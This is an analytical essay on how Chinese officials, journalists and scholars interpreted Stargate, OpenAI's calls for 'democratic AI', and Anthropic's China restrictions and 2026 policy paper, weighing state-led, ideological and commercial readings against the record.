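Li Zheng (2025) discussed Stargate in *“星际之门”困局需合作才能解* in mid-May, when reports said that investment was far behind plan. Li is deputy director of American studies at CICIR, the think tank linked to the security ministry. He called Stargate a project promoted jointly by OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, and wrote that Trump had once "endorsed" it (the quotation marks are Li's). The Chinese verb, *beishu*, originally meant signing the back of a cheque, and people now use it for lending one's name to someone else's undertaking.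 Scientific American used a similar word in a headline, calling Stargate a "Trump-Endorsed" plan.

Li noted that some people called Stargate the Manhattan Project of the AI age, after the wartime programme in which the US government built the atomic bomb. He thought the comparison failed because Stargate, unlike the Manhattan Project, has to earn continuing returns from the market, including markets abroad. This makes it vulnerable in ways that a state programme isn't. According to Li, Trump's tariffs had raised the cost of building data centres by 5 to 15 per cent, mostly through steel and aluminium. Uncertainty about further tariffs made financing harder, and other countries might retaliate against American technology and digital services.

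He also objected that outspending everyone would not guarantee a lead in AI, regardless of who was paying. Nuclear and space technology had clear goals and settled technical routes, so whoever spent most early on tended to stay ahead. The technical route in AI had changed several times within a few years, and DeepSeek had found a cheaper one.

In Li's account, the government is damaging a project that its own president endorsed. Jervis expected foreign observers to miss this kind of internal conflict. Li also saw politics in the companies' plans. He wrote that Stargate followed the logic of "sovereign AI", the idea that each country can build a complete AI industry of its own and compete on that basis. When OpenAI began offering to build data centres with other countries, he found its talk of promoting "democratic AI" strongly ideological. But he read the offer itself as a sign that the companies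 needed foreign partners for economic reasons and were having to return to ordinary international cooperation.

Part of the difference between the two men may come from expertise, as Jervis's hypothesis would predict, since Li studies the United States professionally. Timing also matters, because Zhu wrote two weeks after the White House event and Li wrote after months of financing trouble. Li's version was also convenient for China in its May 2025 tariff dispute with Washington, because it described American tariffs hurting a flagship American project. His separation of company from state looks correct on the facts below, but an author with his job would have had reason to write it even if it were wrong.

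### A Stargate with state contracts

Li Shushu and Yang Guoliang (2025), two science-policy researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, gave the strongest reading of Stargate as a government strategy. In *美国“星际之门项目”对我国AI发展带来的挑战与启示*, they called it a long-term strategic plan and an important part of America's overall AI strategy. They acknowledged that Oracle, OpenAI and SoftBank would provide the money, but described a project with multi-year government contracts, the same priority as defence programmes, limits on foreigners' board seats, an ethics framework and a body to audit the spending.

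Neither OpenAI's announcement nor Trump's remarks contained such a programme, and Li and Yang gave no source for it. Two of its features match a November 2024 recommendation by the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to develop AGI, with multi-year contracts and the Pentagon's top priority rating. Li and Yang may have confused that recommendation with Stargate. They also wrote that Stargate had tightened export controls further, but the controls they described date from 13 January, a week before Trump took office.

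Their vocabulary suggests another explanation. They wrote that the American project emphasised "concentrating forces to do big things", a stock Chinese phrase for the advantage of state-led mobilisation. This is a clear example of Jervis's point about reading one's own political system into another. Describing Stargate as state-led also helped their case that China should learn from the model and put more public money into AI, which would be weaker if the Americans were relying on private investors.

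The paper acknowledges funding from a science ministry project on national planning, but it is not a ministry statement. The project's number suggests that it began in 2024, before Stargate existed. Still, the paper was written for people who plan Chinese science policy, so its mistakes could matter more than a columnist's.

### The words that assign the project

A writer's choice of grammatical subject often shows whose project he takes Stargate to be. A digest by Peking University's Institute of International and Strategic Studies, summarising a British think tank's paper on Stargate, reported that Trump had announced an investment of 500 billion dollars and did not mention the companies in that sentence. Chinese makes this easy, because a writer can put "will invest" after "Trump announced" without naming the investor, and most readers will assume it is Trump.

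| Text | Wording | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Xinhua | An investment "from OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle" | The companies; Trump announces |
| Xu | The three companies "will jointly invest" | The companies |
| Global Times | Moves that show what "the Trump administration is prioritizing" | The government |
| Yan | "Trump's" project in the headline; "they" lack the money | The president, then the companies |
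| Peking University's IISS | Trump announced "will invest 500 billion dollars" | The president |
| Zhu | "Washington's" gamble | The government |
| Li and Yang | "A long-term strategic plan" | The government, with company money |
| Li Zheng | "Jointly promoted" by three companies; Trump "endorsed" it | The companies |

The plain news reports are the most accurate about who was investing. Except for Li Zheng, writers who explained the project tended to make it sound more like a government project.

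American sources also described Stargate in national terms. *What is Stargate?*, published by the US government broadcaster VOA, cited experts who said the goal was to turn the country into a "computing power empire". The Global Times used the same phrase six months later. Chinese writers who treated Stargate as a national project were sometimes only repeating what Americans had said about it.

### July 2025: delays and the AI Action Plan

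On 22 July 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Stargate was struggling. The next day the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, with more than 90 policy measures. Chinese reporters therefore had a struggling company project and a real government strategy to write about at the same time.

Ni (2025), in *“星际之门”还未开启,美国又放“大招”?*, combines both readings. The headline asks whether America is making another "big move" before Stargate has even opened, which makes both sound like moves by the United States. But the article describes the delays in terms of the companies involved. SoftBank and OpenAI disagreed over where to build, and had cut their target for the year to one small data centre. Oracle's chief executive, Safra Catz, had told investors that Stargate was "not formed yet". OpenAI then announced a deal with Oracle for another 4.5 gigawatts of capacity, which seemed to Ni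 to be a response to the bad press.

Ni also relayed an Associated Press report that the plan's core ideas came from podcasts by Silicon Valley figures who had backed Trump's campaign. A day later, Li Ziyu's *特朗普政府“AI行动计划”被抨击* (2025) led with American critics who called the plan a disguised gift to big technology companies. One of them, Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, said that technology billionaires had written the plan for themselves.

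In January, Tian and others had seen the government's purposes behind a company announcement. Here Chinese journalists relayed the opposite claim, that company interests were behind a government document. Both claims make the United States look bad, so printing both is weak evidence of what the Global Times group's editors believe. It does show that they did not automatically attribute everything to Washington.

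Later Chinese writing on the American build-out focuses more on companies and markets. In October 2025 Zhuo, Li and Chen, in *“人工智能雄心”冲击美国电网*, reported on the strain on the electricity grid and attributed the "ambition" in their headline to big technology companies. In *Three Warnings from the U.S. AI Dilemma*, Shen (2026), an economist at Peking University, worried about a possible bubble and whether the investment would pay off. The political reading persisted. Cai and Wang (2026), in *从技术到权力*, a study of AI strategy in Trump's second term, noted that Chinese scholars were examining how the "technology right", Silicon Valley's pro-Trump wing, influences his AI policy. That research at least treats the companies as having their own aims.

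### Who paid, who planned and what got built

Washington neither started nor paid for Stargate, which counts against reading it as a state project. Goldman (2025) reported that the first 100 billion dollars was to come from the four funders OpenAI had named. Sullivan (2025) wrote in *The Oval Office ‘Stargate Project’ reveal was just more tech industry genuflecting* that the project would get no government subsidies. The funder closest to any state was MGX, which S&P Global described as the United Arab Emirates' investment fund.

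The plan also predated Trump's return to office. Verdict pointed out that the technology publication The Information had first reported it in March 2024. OpenAI was then planning the data centres with Microsoft. Ni's January report included this history, so it was available in Chinese from the first days.

Trump's promise of emergency declarations is the best evidence for the government-intent reading, and Zhu was right to give it weight, because a president who offers to clear obstacles for a project wants it to succeed. But OpenAI had sought this kind of help before Trump took office. Ni also reported that in autumn 2024 the company wrote to Biden's commerce department that slow permits could delay its data centres. Trump was more enthusiastic about helping than Biden had been. Just Security quoted Trump himself describing Stargate as "a new American company".

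The construction record since then looks like a collection of business deals. In September 2025, when the partners announced five more sites, Reuters' *Stargate to Build $500 Billion AI Data Centers* (2025) called Stargate a "private-sector initiative". By late 2026 several of the sites were well advanced or under contract:

- **Abilene, Texas:** San Angelo LIVE!'s *Abbott Says OpenAI Commits to Comply with Texas Data Center Standards* (2026) put the plan for this campus at eight buildings. Steel frames were up by September 2025.
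- **Shackelford County, Texas:** Vantage Data Centers is building a campus called Stargate Frontier for OpenAI. Thomas (2026), in the *Cleanview Newsletter*, reported in November that construction was well under way and that the state had approved 620 gas engines to power it.
- **New Mexico:** Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* listed this site as under construction in September 2026. Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI uses them.
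- **A 10-gigawatt campus:** OpenAI leased this in August 2026 from SB Energy, a SoftBank company, according to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*.

Leases and permits do not guarantee a working data centre, and in July 2026 ServerNews' *Stargate* (2026) relayed a trade-press warning that the project still faced serious risks. Even so, Chinese writers who doubted in 2025 that anything would come of it were too pessimistic.

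The obstacles in 2026 were local and political, and presidential support had evidently not removed the need to win over state regulators and voters. Texas paused approvals of gas plants for data centres for two months before it granted the Frontier permit, and Thomas noted that the governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, had campaigned on pausing all data-centre permits. After the November elections, in which other candidates who favoured restrictions also won, OpenAI was discussing whether to revise its capacity plans for 2027, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026). OpenAI responded to the results with new commitments. *OpenAI promises to listen to communities on data centres after election result* (Combs, 2026) and *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations* (Deutscher, 2026) covered them on 5 November.

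These facts best fit Li Zheng's description of Stargate as a private project that the president endorsed and tried to help. A weaker version of the argument in Zhu's column also holds, since the administration wanted American leadership in AI and saw Stargate as a way to get it. A dual-purpose reading fits fairly precisely, because the companies' need for computing power explains the plan and the money, and Trump's politics explain the White House launch and the offer of emergency powers. The facts do not support Li and Yang's version, with its state contracts and defence priority.

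### Were China's own funding plans a response?

China's spending might be better evidence of how Beijing read Stargate than its commentary. If Beijing had seen Stargate as an American state offensive, it might have responded with state funds. Two Chinese plans from January 2025 look at first like such a response.

The first is a national AI investment fund of 60.06 billion yuan, about 8.2 billion dollars, which is unlikely to have been a response to Stargate. The English Global Times report mentioned it directly after Tian's remarks on the race with America, which suggests a connection. But the report came out barely a day after the White House event and, citing another newspaper, already described the fund as "recently set up". A state investment partnership of that size takes longer than that to assemble. The fund was also worth less than 2 per cent of Stargate's stated goal, so it would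 have been a weak response.

It is harder to tell whether the second plan was a response to Stargate. In the days after the launch, reports appeared that the state-owned Bank of China would provide one trillion yuan, about 137 billion dollars, to the AI industry over five years. Bank officials had probably been preparing the programme for longer than a few days, though they could have announced it early or raised the figure after hearing Trump's. None of the Chinese articles on Stargate discussed above linked the bank's plan to the project.

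Foreign writers were quicker to see a Chinese reaction to Stargate. López, in *China is Keeping a Close Eye on the Stargate Project*, wrote that China's response was "already underway". His main evidence was that by June 2024, seven months before Trump announced Stargate, China had built or was building at least 250 advanced data centres and similar facilities.

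## Ideology: the readings of calls for democratic leadership in AI

In October 2024, three months before the Stargate announcement, Dario Amodei proposed that the world's democracies band together to stay ahead in AI. OpenAI made similar appeals in March and May 2025. All three texts divided countries by political system and placed China on the opposing side, so Chinese readers had good reason to call them ideological, though it remained unclear whose ideology the texts expressed.

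### What Amodei and OpenAI proposed

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei saw no strong reason to think that AI would favour democracy by itself, since it could also help dictators with propaganda and surveillance. His "current guess" at a remedy was an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, build AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use its lead for military superiority and share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. As its support grew, it would isolate its worst adversaries until they were better off no longer competing with it.

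Amodei hoped this could lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union fell and liberal democracy seemed to have won. He thought it would require close cooperation between private AI companies and democratic governments. He also hoped AI would weaken repressive governments from within. He imagined everyone carrying an AI that dictators would be powerless to block, a version of Srđa Popović, an activist who helped topple the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević. A security official in Beijing would probably read that passage as a threat, whoever he thought was behind it.

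On 13 March 2025, OpenAI replied to the White House's request for advice on its AI Action Plan. In the submission, Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, called DeepSeek "state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available". He warned that the Communist Party could compel DeepSeek to manipulate its models, and that Chinese law required it to hand over user data on demand.

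Lehane wanted to keep the three tiers of countries in the "AI diffusion rule", a late Biden-era regulation on exports of advanced chips, but change which countries belonged in each. Countries that committed to democratic AI principles could join the top tier. The second tier would be only for countries with a history of letting controlled chips leak to China and its partners. China and a few aligned countries would make up the third and have no access to "democratic AI systems". Much of this reads like a sales plan. Lehane defined the "total addressable market" as the whole world minus China and its few allies, and the "serviceable" market as the countries that prefer to build "on democratic rails".

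Lehane also cited China to support requests that had little to do with democracy. He counted 781 AI bills in American states and wrote that such laws helped China because they were easier to enforce against domestic companies. He wrote that the race was "effectively over" if Chinese developers could train on copyrighted material and American ones could not. He also asked for tax credits and loans for data centres, quicker federal purchasing and faster security clearances.

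On 7 May OpenAI (2025) launched OpenAI for Countries. It offered, "in coordination with the US government", to help other countries build data centres, to supply their citizens with a customised ChatGPT and to set up national start-up funds. In return, partner countries would invest in Stargate, "and thus in continued US-led AI leadership". In a companion document on security, OpenAI listed a coalition for "U.S.-built democratic AI" among three guiding principles and wrote that it was in contact with the American agencies that oversee export controls. Expansion abroad was also one key to making the company's enormous investments pay off, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025).

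### What Chinese officials were answering

In early 2025, Chinese officials made several statements that sound like replies to calls for democratic leadership in AI, but they were answering questions about other matters.

On 10 February, a reporter asked the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun about the worldwide interest in DeepSeek. He said that China opposed "drawing ideological lines", overstretching the concept of national security and politicising economic and technological issues, according to the Global Times article *China opposes drawing ideological lines, says FM* (2025). Most of his answer promoted Chinese AI and offered cooperation, and he ended with a pun on the company's name. Two days later, the Global Times reported, he repeated the three objections when asked about a speech in Paris in which Vice President JD Vance had accused authoritarian regimes of using AI to control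 their citizens. The clearest official complaint about ideology in this period was therefore a response to an American politician.

In March 2025 the word "ideological" no longer appeared in the reported objections. Lou Qinjian, spokesperson for the annual session of China's legislature, was asked on 4 March about DeepSeek's popularity and concerns over AI. *NPC spokesperson explains how China ensures data privacy, security* (2025), from the state broadcaster's international channel CGTN, quoted only his objections about national security and politicisation. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning made the same two objections on 10 March, when AFP asked about a report that Trump was considering restrictions on DeepSeek, and added that China would protect its companies' lawful rights (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on March 10, 2025*, 2025). OpenAI sent its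 submission on 13 March, so none of these remarks could have been about it.

The ministry had chances to respond to OpenAI's submission at three later briefings, but no reporter asked about it and Mao did not bring it up. On 14 March China Daily invited Mao to talk about AI in China's own economic plans, and she did. On 17 March nobody raised AI. On 18 March Reuters asked about the US Commerce Department's ban on DeepSeek on government devices, and Mao gave almost exactly the answer she had given on 10 March.

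This silence is somewhat more informative than the silence about Stargate, because Stargate took nothing away from China, while OpenAI was now asking for measures that would hurt Chinese companies, including bans on some Chinese models. Yet the ministry commented only on bans that the US government had imposed or was reportedly considering. The ministry may distinguish a company's request from a government's decision, or it may just answer whatever reporters ask, and three briefings are too few to tell which.

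The dropped word is even weaker evidence. Guo may have objected to ideological lines because Vance and others were drawing them, while Mao was answering a question about bans. But these are stock phrases, and spokespeople may shorten them for no particular reason. By June 2026, Mao was saying that AI should not "slide into an arena of confrontation", as reported in Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026). That wording is general enough to cover Vance, Lehane and Amodei, and it attributes nothing to any of them.

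### Columnists and the state broadcaster

On 6 March 2025, a week before OpenAI's submission, Global Times published *What is behind the rise of ‘China AI threat’ narrative* (2025), a column by Ding Gang, a senior editor at People's Daily. Ding blamed the narrative on Pentagon officials, think-tank experts and the Western press. He said it combined a Cold War mentality, fear of losing technological leadership and "a splash of ideological coloring". He drew a comparison with CoCom, the Cold War body through which the United States and its allies kept advanced technology from the socialist countries.

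Ding treated ideology as a minor factor and thought the real cause was Washington's fear that a stronger China would challenge its hegemony. He named no AI company, although American companies had been warning about China for years and some of them wanted money or lighter regulation in return. Including them would have given him a second explanation for the threat story, that companies profit from it. His column explains the whole debate by the US government's intentions and gives little indication of how he would have read OpenAI.

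CGTN's *OpenAI targets China's DeepSeek in letter to U.S. government* (2025), published on 16 March, accurately described OpenAI as a company petitioning its government. It quoted no Chinese official. It wrongly said that Lehane had accused DeepSeek of "intellectual property theft". He had written that DeepSeek's models were more willing to give instructions for such theft, and that this reflected the party's attitude to American property rights. More surprisingly, CGTN left out everything OpenAI wanted for itself, including the copyright request, which a journalist could have used to argue that the company was using China as an excuse.

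By November, CGTN was treating OpenAI and the US government as a single actor. Its article *Innovation or 'theft'?* presented OpenAI's January 2025 statement accusing Chinese companies of copying American models as part of the same "threat narrative" as remarks by David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser. Its evidence was that the two came almost simultaneously and that OpenAI had asked to work more closely with the government. Timing alone can't show coordination, because both were reacting to DeepSeek's sudden success. The article also noted that Sacks had acknowledged DeepSeek's innovation, which weakens the claim that he was part of a campaign to portray it as theft. It did not consider that OpenAI might simply want to discredit a cheaper competitor.

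Chinese commentary on the phrase "democratic AI" itself (民主人工智能) seems scarce. Li Zheng called the phrase strongly ideological in his column on Stargate, but he also looked for an economic motive behind the offer.

A harsher commercial reading came from the West. The Internet Governance Project, a group of academics who study internet policy, wrote that OpenAI meant "using our product" when it spoke of alignment with democratic values. They pointed out that OpenAI defined democratic AI partly as free competition while asking for protection from Chinese competitors. In their view, OpenAI wanted to become a national champion, promoted and protected by the state. In this dual-purpose reading, OpenAI would gain markets and the US government would gain political influence in the countries that built on American systems.

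The group also disputed OpenAI's description of DeepSeek, writing that it was neither state-subsidised nor state-controlled and that OpenAI had confused the app, which runs in China, with the model, which anyone can download and modify. OpenAI's evidence was mostly that Chinese law could compel DeepSeek to obey, which does not show that the party ran it. Lehane was making much the same inference about DeepSeek that Zhu Shuai had made about Stargate, and Jervis's hypothesis predicts that both sides will make this error.

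### Who steers whom

Chinese scholars have looked beyond the slogans about democratic leadership to the relationship between American companies and their government, and some think the companies are in charge.

Li Ruixiang, a researcher at Xiamen University, made the boldest version of this case in the Beijing Cultural Review, a journal of political ideas. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding summarised his argument in ChinAI's *Around the Horn (26th episode)*. Li argues that the American AI giants have become "quasi-sovereign entities" and that they influence public policy comprehensively. He concludes that China should follow a different model that upholds national sovereignty and keeps private AI firms from overriding the public interest. If he is right, the calls for democratic AI are evidence of what companies want the American state to do.

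The first premise looks too strong. In its submission, OpenAI largely asks for things that only a government could give it, which an entity with anything like sovereign power would not have to do. Lehane noted that overriding state laws would take an act of Congress. The second premise is easier to defend, but every large lobby seeks influence over policy. The conclusion that China should restrain its own companies also requires that private influence usually goes against the public interest. Many people in China and elsewhere believe this, but the American example alone doesn't establish it.

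Zhou Yijiang of Tongji University makes a narrower argument in *超越游说* (2025), a study of the European Union's AI Act. He notes that American technology companies failed to stop Europe's earlier data-protection law but had marked influence on the AI Act and its rules. He attributes the difference to new sources of power: Europe needs the companies' technology, its regulators need their help with enforcement, and policymakers defer to their expertise. One of their methods, he writes, was to mobilise the US government to put pressure on Europe, so in his account Washington is an instrument of the companies, at least on that issue.

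If Zhou's account is right, the company's demand should come before the government's action, which can be checked. Chinese work on the "technology right" (技术右翼), such as Zhang Chengxin's 2026 article in the journal International Forum, raises the same issue inside the United States.

Cai and Wang reach nearly the opposite conclusion in their study of Trump's second term. They argue in steps:

1. Under Obama, Trump's first term and Biden, the US government treated AI as a tool for national development. Companies were innovators to support and also firms to regulate.
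2. Trump now treats AI as a component of national power, and as a display of his own.
3. He has therefore brought the companies that control AI into the machinery that carries out state power.
4. When a company's technology threatens his power, he restricts it.

For the third step, they point to government appointments such as Jacob Helberg's, a former Palantir executive who became an under secretary of state. They also cite military work, including a May 2026 agreement that let seven companies deploy AI on the Pentagon's most secret networks. The military examples are good evidence that companies carry out state tasks.

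The rest of Cai and Wang's evidence could support Li Ruixiang equally well. A former executive in government may bring the company's views into the state or the state's wishes back to the company. Cai and Wang also mention the comments that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon sent on the AI Action Plan, but the White House (2025) received more than 10,000 comments from all sorts of people and organisations, so sending one doesn't show influence. Cai and Wang describe Stargate as a joint investment by government and companies, although by their own account the companies supply the money.

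The fourth step makes the argument hard to refute, because Trump's help for a company counts as using it to build power and his punishment of one counts as protecting that power. Cai and Wang cite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as an example of punishment. The dispute does show that the government could hurt a company, but it also shows a company refusing to do what the government wanted, which fits poorly with the idea that companies have become the government's executors.

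Cai Cuihong gave a more balanced account in *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China*, an interview Guancha.cn published in August 2026. She described government and Silicon Valley as depending on and constraining each other. The government needs models, chips, cloud services and skilled people, while companies need permits, energy, contracts, export licences and protection abroad. She said the companies also disagree among themselves, mainly because their business models differ, though nearly everyone agrees that China is the main competitor.

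She gave an example of how useful that agreement can be. In a dispute over a data centre in Utah, someone linked the local opponents to China and later conceded there was no evidence. Cai thought a national security story had been used to hide a conflict of local interests. The same explanation could apply to Lehane's argument that state AI laws help China.

Cai also argued in the party journal Qiushi that the dominance of American technology companies harms countries around the world, according to Tracking People's Daily's *Cai Cuihong on the Nature & Harms of America's Digital Hegemony*. There she treats the market dominance of several competing firms as the hegemony of one country. The Guancha interviewer had asked her about divisions among Americans, and Qiushi presumably had not, so the difference between the two pieces may reflect the occasion more than her beliefs. Still, the difference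 is a reason not to judge a Chinese scholar's view of American companies from one article.

### The same language under Biden and Trump

If the companies' talk of democracy were scripted by the state, it should have changed when state policy did. Cai and Wang describe such a change in policy, though they do not compare it with company slogans. They write that the Biden administration saw AI as a central arena of "democracy against authoritarianism", while Trump's second administration no longer sorts friends from enemies by democracy or values. Any country willing to adopt American technology and obey American export rules can be a trusted partner, and Washington has courted the United Arab Emirates on those terms. *Trump Administration 2.0 and the New Stage of China-US AI Competition* (Lu and Cai, 2025) also describes the new policy as "America First" and stripped of ethical concerns.

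The companies kept using the old vocabulary. Amodei proposed his coalition under Biden, and OpenAI used the language repeatedly under Trump. In *Ideas to Power Democratic AI* (2025), OpenAI told Europeans that China was advancing an "autocratic version of AI". Seventeen months into Trump's term, in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), it still described its mission as building "democratic AI".

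This counts against the idea that OpenAI was repeating government doctrine, but less than it first appears. Cai and Wang probably exaggerate the change, since Vance attacked authoritarian regimes in Paris and Trump's AI Action Plan, which they quote, calls for open models based on American values. Both administrations also saw China as the main rival, so steady language could reflect a strategy that both parties share. OpenAI also adapted to its readers. Lehane opened by quoting a Trump executive order and wrote that OpenAI agreed with the administration about freedom and prosperity.

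What OpenAI asked for, and what it got, is better evidence than its vocabulary.

| OpenAI's request, March 2025 | What the Trump administration did |
|---|---|
| Protect AI companies from state laws | Ordered a review of state AI laws in December 2025; proposed a single federal framework in March 2026 |
| Promote American AI abroad | Ordered an AI export programme in July 2025 |
| Speed up approval of data centres | Ordered faster federal permits in July 2025 |
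| Keep three tiers of countries, with the top one open to those that commit to democratic AI | Scrapped the diffusion rule in May 2025 |

The administration acted on OpenAI's requests to reduce regulation or open markets. This doesn't prove that OpenAI caused the policies, because other companies wanted similar things and Trump was already inclined to agree. But six days after OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, the administration discarded the one rule that would have turned "democratic AI" into government policy. This was only a partial loss for OpenAI, which had also asked for an end to the rule's limits on computing power for each country. A Chinese reader who took OpenAI's submission as a statement of Trump's policy would have been right about state laws and exports but wrong about democracy.

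OpenAI also meant something different by "democratic" than the Biden administration had. In Cai and Wang's account, the Biden administration feared that misuse of AI would damage democratic institutions, so it gave controlling risks as much weight as developing the technology. OpenAI defined democratic AI in terms of a free market, freedom for developers and users, and limits on governments' use of AI to control people. Lehane then used the term to argue for less regulation.

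OpenAI's definition does not mention elections, so investors from countries without democratic governments could pay for the "democratic" infrastructure. MGX, one of Stargate's first funders, comes from an Emirati monarchy. This might have embarrassed a company that believed in a contest between political systems, but would not have troubled one that needed capital and customers. Commercial motives therefore explain OpenAI's slogan better than state doctrine does. Amodei is harder to explain this way, because his company kept arguing for chip controls even after it had fallen out with Washington.

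## Commercial interest: the readings of Anthropic's China restrictions and policy paper

Commercial motives are harder to attribute to Anthropic than to OpenAI, because Anthropic turned away paying customers in September 2025. But by May 2026, writers at the newspaper of China's science ministry were attributing its views on China to its business interests.

On a commercial reading, a company makes a statement because it gains from it, and without that gain would have kept quiet or said something else. The gain alone doesn't establish this, since most company statements help the company somehow. Chinese writers have put forward four such readings of Anthropic, and different facts would count against each.

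- Hiding weakness: Anthropic is losing on price or quality and talks about security to cover it. Strong sales and leading models would count against this.
- Blocking a rival: Anthropic wants the government to hold back its competitors. It should then avoid steps that hand those competitors customers.
- Winning contracts: Anthropic wants government work or gentler treatment. It should then give way when the government insists on something.
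- Raising a valuation: Anthropic is really addressing investors. Its line should then change with its need for money.

### The ban and the first replies

Before September 2025, Anthropic already refused to serve companies based in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, but some of them used Claude through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. A new rule, announced on 4 September (5 September in Beijing), barred any company in which firms from those countries directly or indirectly own more than 50 per cent. According to RTÉ's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*, Anthropic warned that such subsidiaries could use Claude to build applications for hostile armed forces and intelligence services. The Decoder reported that Anthropic also worried they could speed up their own AI development through distillation. The rule could affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, among others.

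*Anthropic to Stop Selling AI Services to China-Owned Groups* (Hughes, 2025) reported that Anthropic understood it would lose some business to rivals. Nicholas Cook, a lawyer with long experience in China, told the news agency AFP that no major American AI company had imposed a formal, public ban of this kind before. He thought the immediate commercial effect might be modest, because Chinese groups were already choosing Chinese models.

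The foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun was asked about the ban at a briefing. He said he was not familiar with the situation, but that China had always opposed the "politicisation, instrumentalisation, and weaponisation" of science, technology and trade. He did not blame Anthropic or Washington in the answer RTÉ quoted.

On 13 September, Science and Technology Daily opened an English-language column called "Clear Voice", which its editors said would correct misconceptions about international scientific cooperation. Liang and Hu (2025) wrote in the first article, *Anthropic's Ban Fails to Curb China's Booming AI Industry*, that the ban was hardly surprising given American "technological suppression" of China, whether it came from "corporate self-awareness" or underlying political forces. That leaves the motive open, though other phrases suggest that Washington was behind the ban. They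 put "voluntarily withdrawing" in quotation marks and told companies like Anthropic not to become "pawns" in the politicization, instrumentalization and weaponization of technology, the same three nouns Guo had used.

They thought the ban was bad business for Anthropic, which was losing revenue and the experience of serving one of the world's largest AI markets. They also thought Chinese developers would do better without American competition, but their evidence for this was thin. It included a Reddit thread in which, they said, most commenters thought the ban would help Chinese models.

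Liang and Hu also quoted an Nvidia spokesperson who had dismissed Anthropic's earlier claims about chip smuggling and said American firms should innovate rather than "tell tall tales". They treated the remark as impartial, although Nvidia wants to sell chips to China and so had a commercial reason to make it.

### What Anthropic proposed in May 2026

In its policy paper of 14 May 2026, Anthropic described two scenarios for 2028. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones and democracies set the rules for AI. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and Chinese companies win customers abroad with cheaper systems that are good enough.

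The argument for getting to the first situation runs as follows:

1. Computing power is the most important input for advanced AI, and China can't make enough of it. Anthropic cited an estimate that Huawei would produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027.
2. Chinese developers stay close anyway, partly through talent. They also smuggle chips, rent restricted ones in foreign data centres and copy American models through distillation.
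3. AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI, so whoever has more computing power should pull further ahead over time.
4. If Washington closes the loopholes soon, the American lead will therefore grow.

Anthropic asked for tighter chip controls, more money to enforce them, action against distillation, and continued promotion of American AI abroad. It also supported safety talks with Chinese experts, which it expected to go best if the United States had a large lead.

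### A lobbying document with three aims

Six days later, *Anthropic's Bid to Curb China's AI Sector Serves Its Own Business Interests* (Tang and Hu, 2026), a comment of a few sentences, said that Anthropic's statements were "essentially aimed at safeguarding its own commercial interests". The full argument followed in "Clear Voice" on 30 May. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (Liang and Hu, 2026) said that Anthropic's policy paper looked more like a public relations or lobbying document than independent research, and noted that the company had advertised for geopolitical analysts to brief government officials, at salaries of up to 295,000 dollars.

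"Lobbying document" is a fair description, since Anthropic wrote the paper for policymakers and ended it with requests. But people also lobby for things they believe in, and a company sincerely worried about China would hire much the same analysts. The argument for a commercial motive therefore depends on the three aims that Liang and Hu attributed to Anthropic.

The first aim is to make Anthropic look better by making Chinese companies look worse. Anthropic did attribute much of the Chinese companies' success to American chips and copied models. But it also credited them with world-class talent and put the American lead at "at least several months", a modest claim for a company promoting itself. Liang and Hu did not assess the merits of Anthropic's proposals and offered no evidence that Chinese developers could manage without American chips. Anthropic cited Chinese AI executives who blamed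 export controls for their shortage of computing power. If the executives are right, Anthropic's claim about chips is true, even though it also serves the company's interests.

The second aim is to weaken competitors. Citing the benchmarking company Morph, Liang and Hu wrote that generating 50 million tokens (the units of text by which developers pay) cost two to three times as much with Anthropic's models as with OpenAI's, and dozens of times as much as with DeepSeek's. Vested Finance's *Can a Chinese Startup Tank the OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs?* reports a smaller gap, from tests in which the firm Artificial Analysis ran each company's best model through the same ten evaluations. Claude cost 4,811 dollars, ChatGPT 3,357 and DeepSeek 1,071, so Claude was about 1.4 times as expensive as ChatGPT and 4.5 times as expensive as DeepSeek. The results can differ this much because models need different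 numbers of tokens to finish the same job. Claude is the most expensive of the three on both measures, and cheaper Chinese models are a real commercial threat.

Anthropic faces that threat mostly outside China, since it doesn't sell in China. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that Chinese developers earned little at home from text models and increasingly depended on foreign customers for growth. Tighter chip controls would make it harder for them to serve those customers. Anthropic was open about this result. In the scenario it prefers for 2028, Chinese companies compete for foreign customers only in a few autocracies. Liang and Hu did not mention that outcome, though it supports their case better than the price comparison does. But it can't show that Anthropic wants the controls for this reason. The controls would also benefit OpenAI and Google, which compete with Anthropic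 too.

The evidence is weakest for the third aim, gaining sales abroad by having Washington promote American AI. Anthropic would benefit, but the Trump administration was already promoting American AI exports, and Anthropic asked it only to continue. The company had little need to write a long policy paper for that, though it may have praised the president's policy to win some favour.

The two "Clear Voice" articles are also hard to reconcile. In 2025, Liang and Hu argued that American restrictions spur Chinese developers on. In 2026, they argued that Anthropic wanted more restrictions to hold those developers back. Both claims can be true if Anthropic misjudges its own interests, but Liang and Hu didn't argue that. The second article does not mention the ban or the revenue Anthropic gave up.

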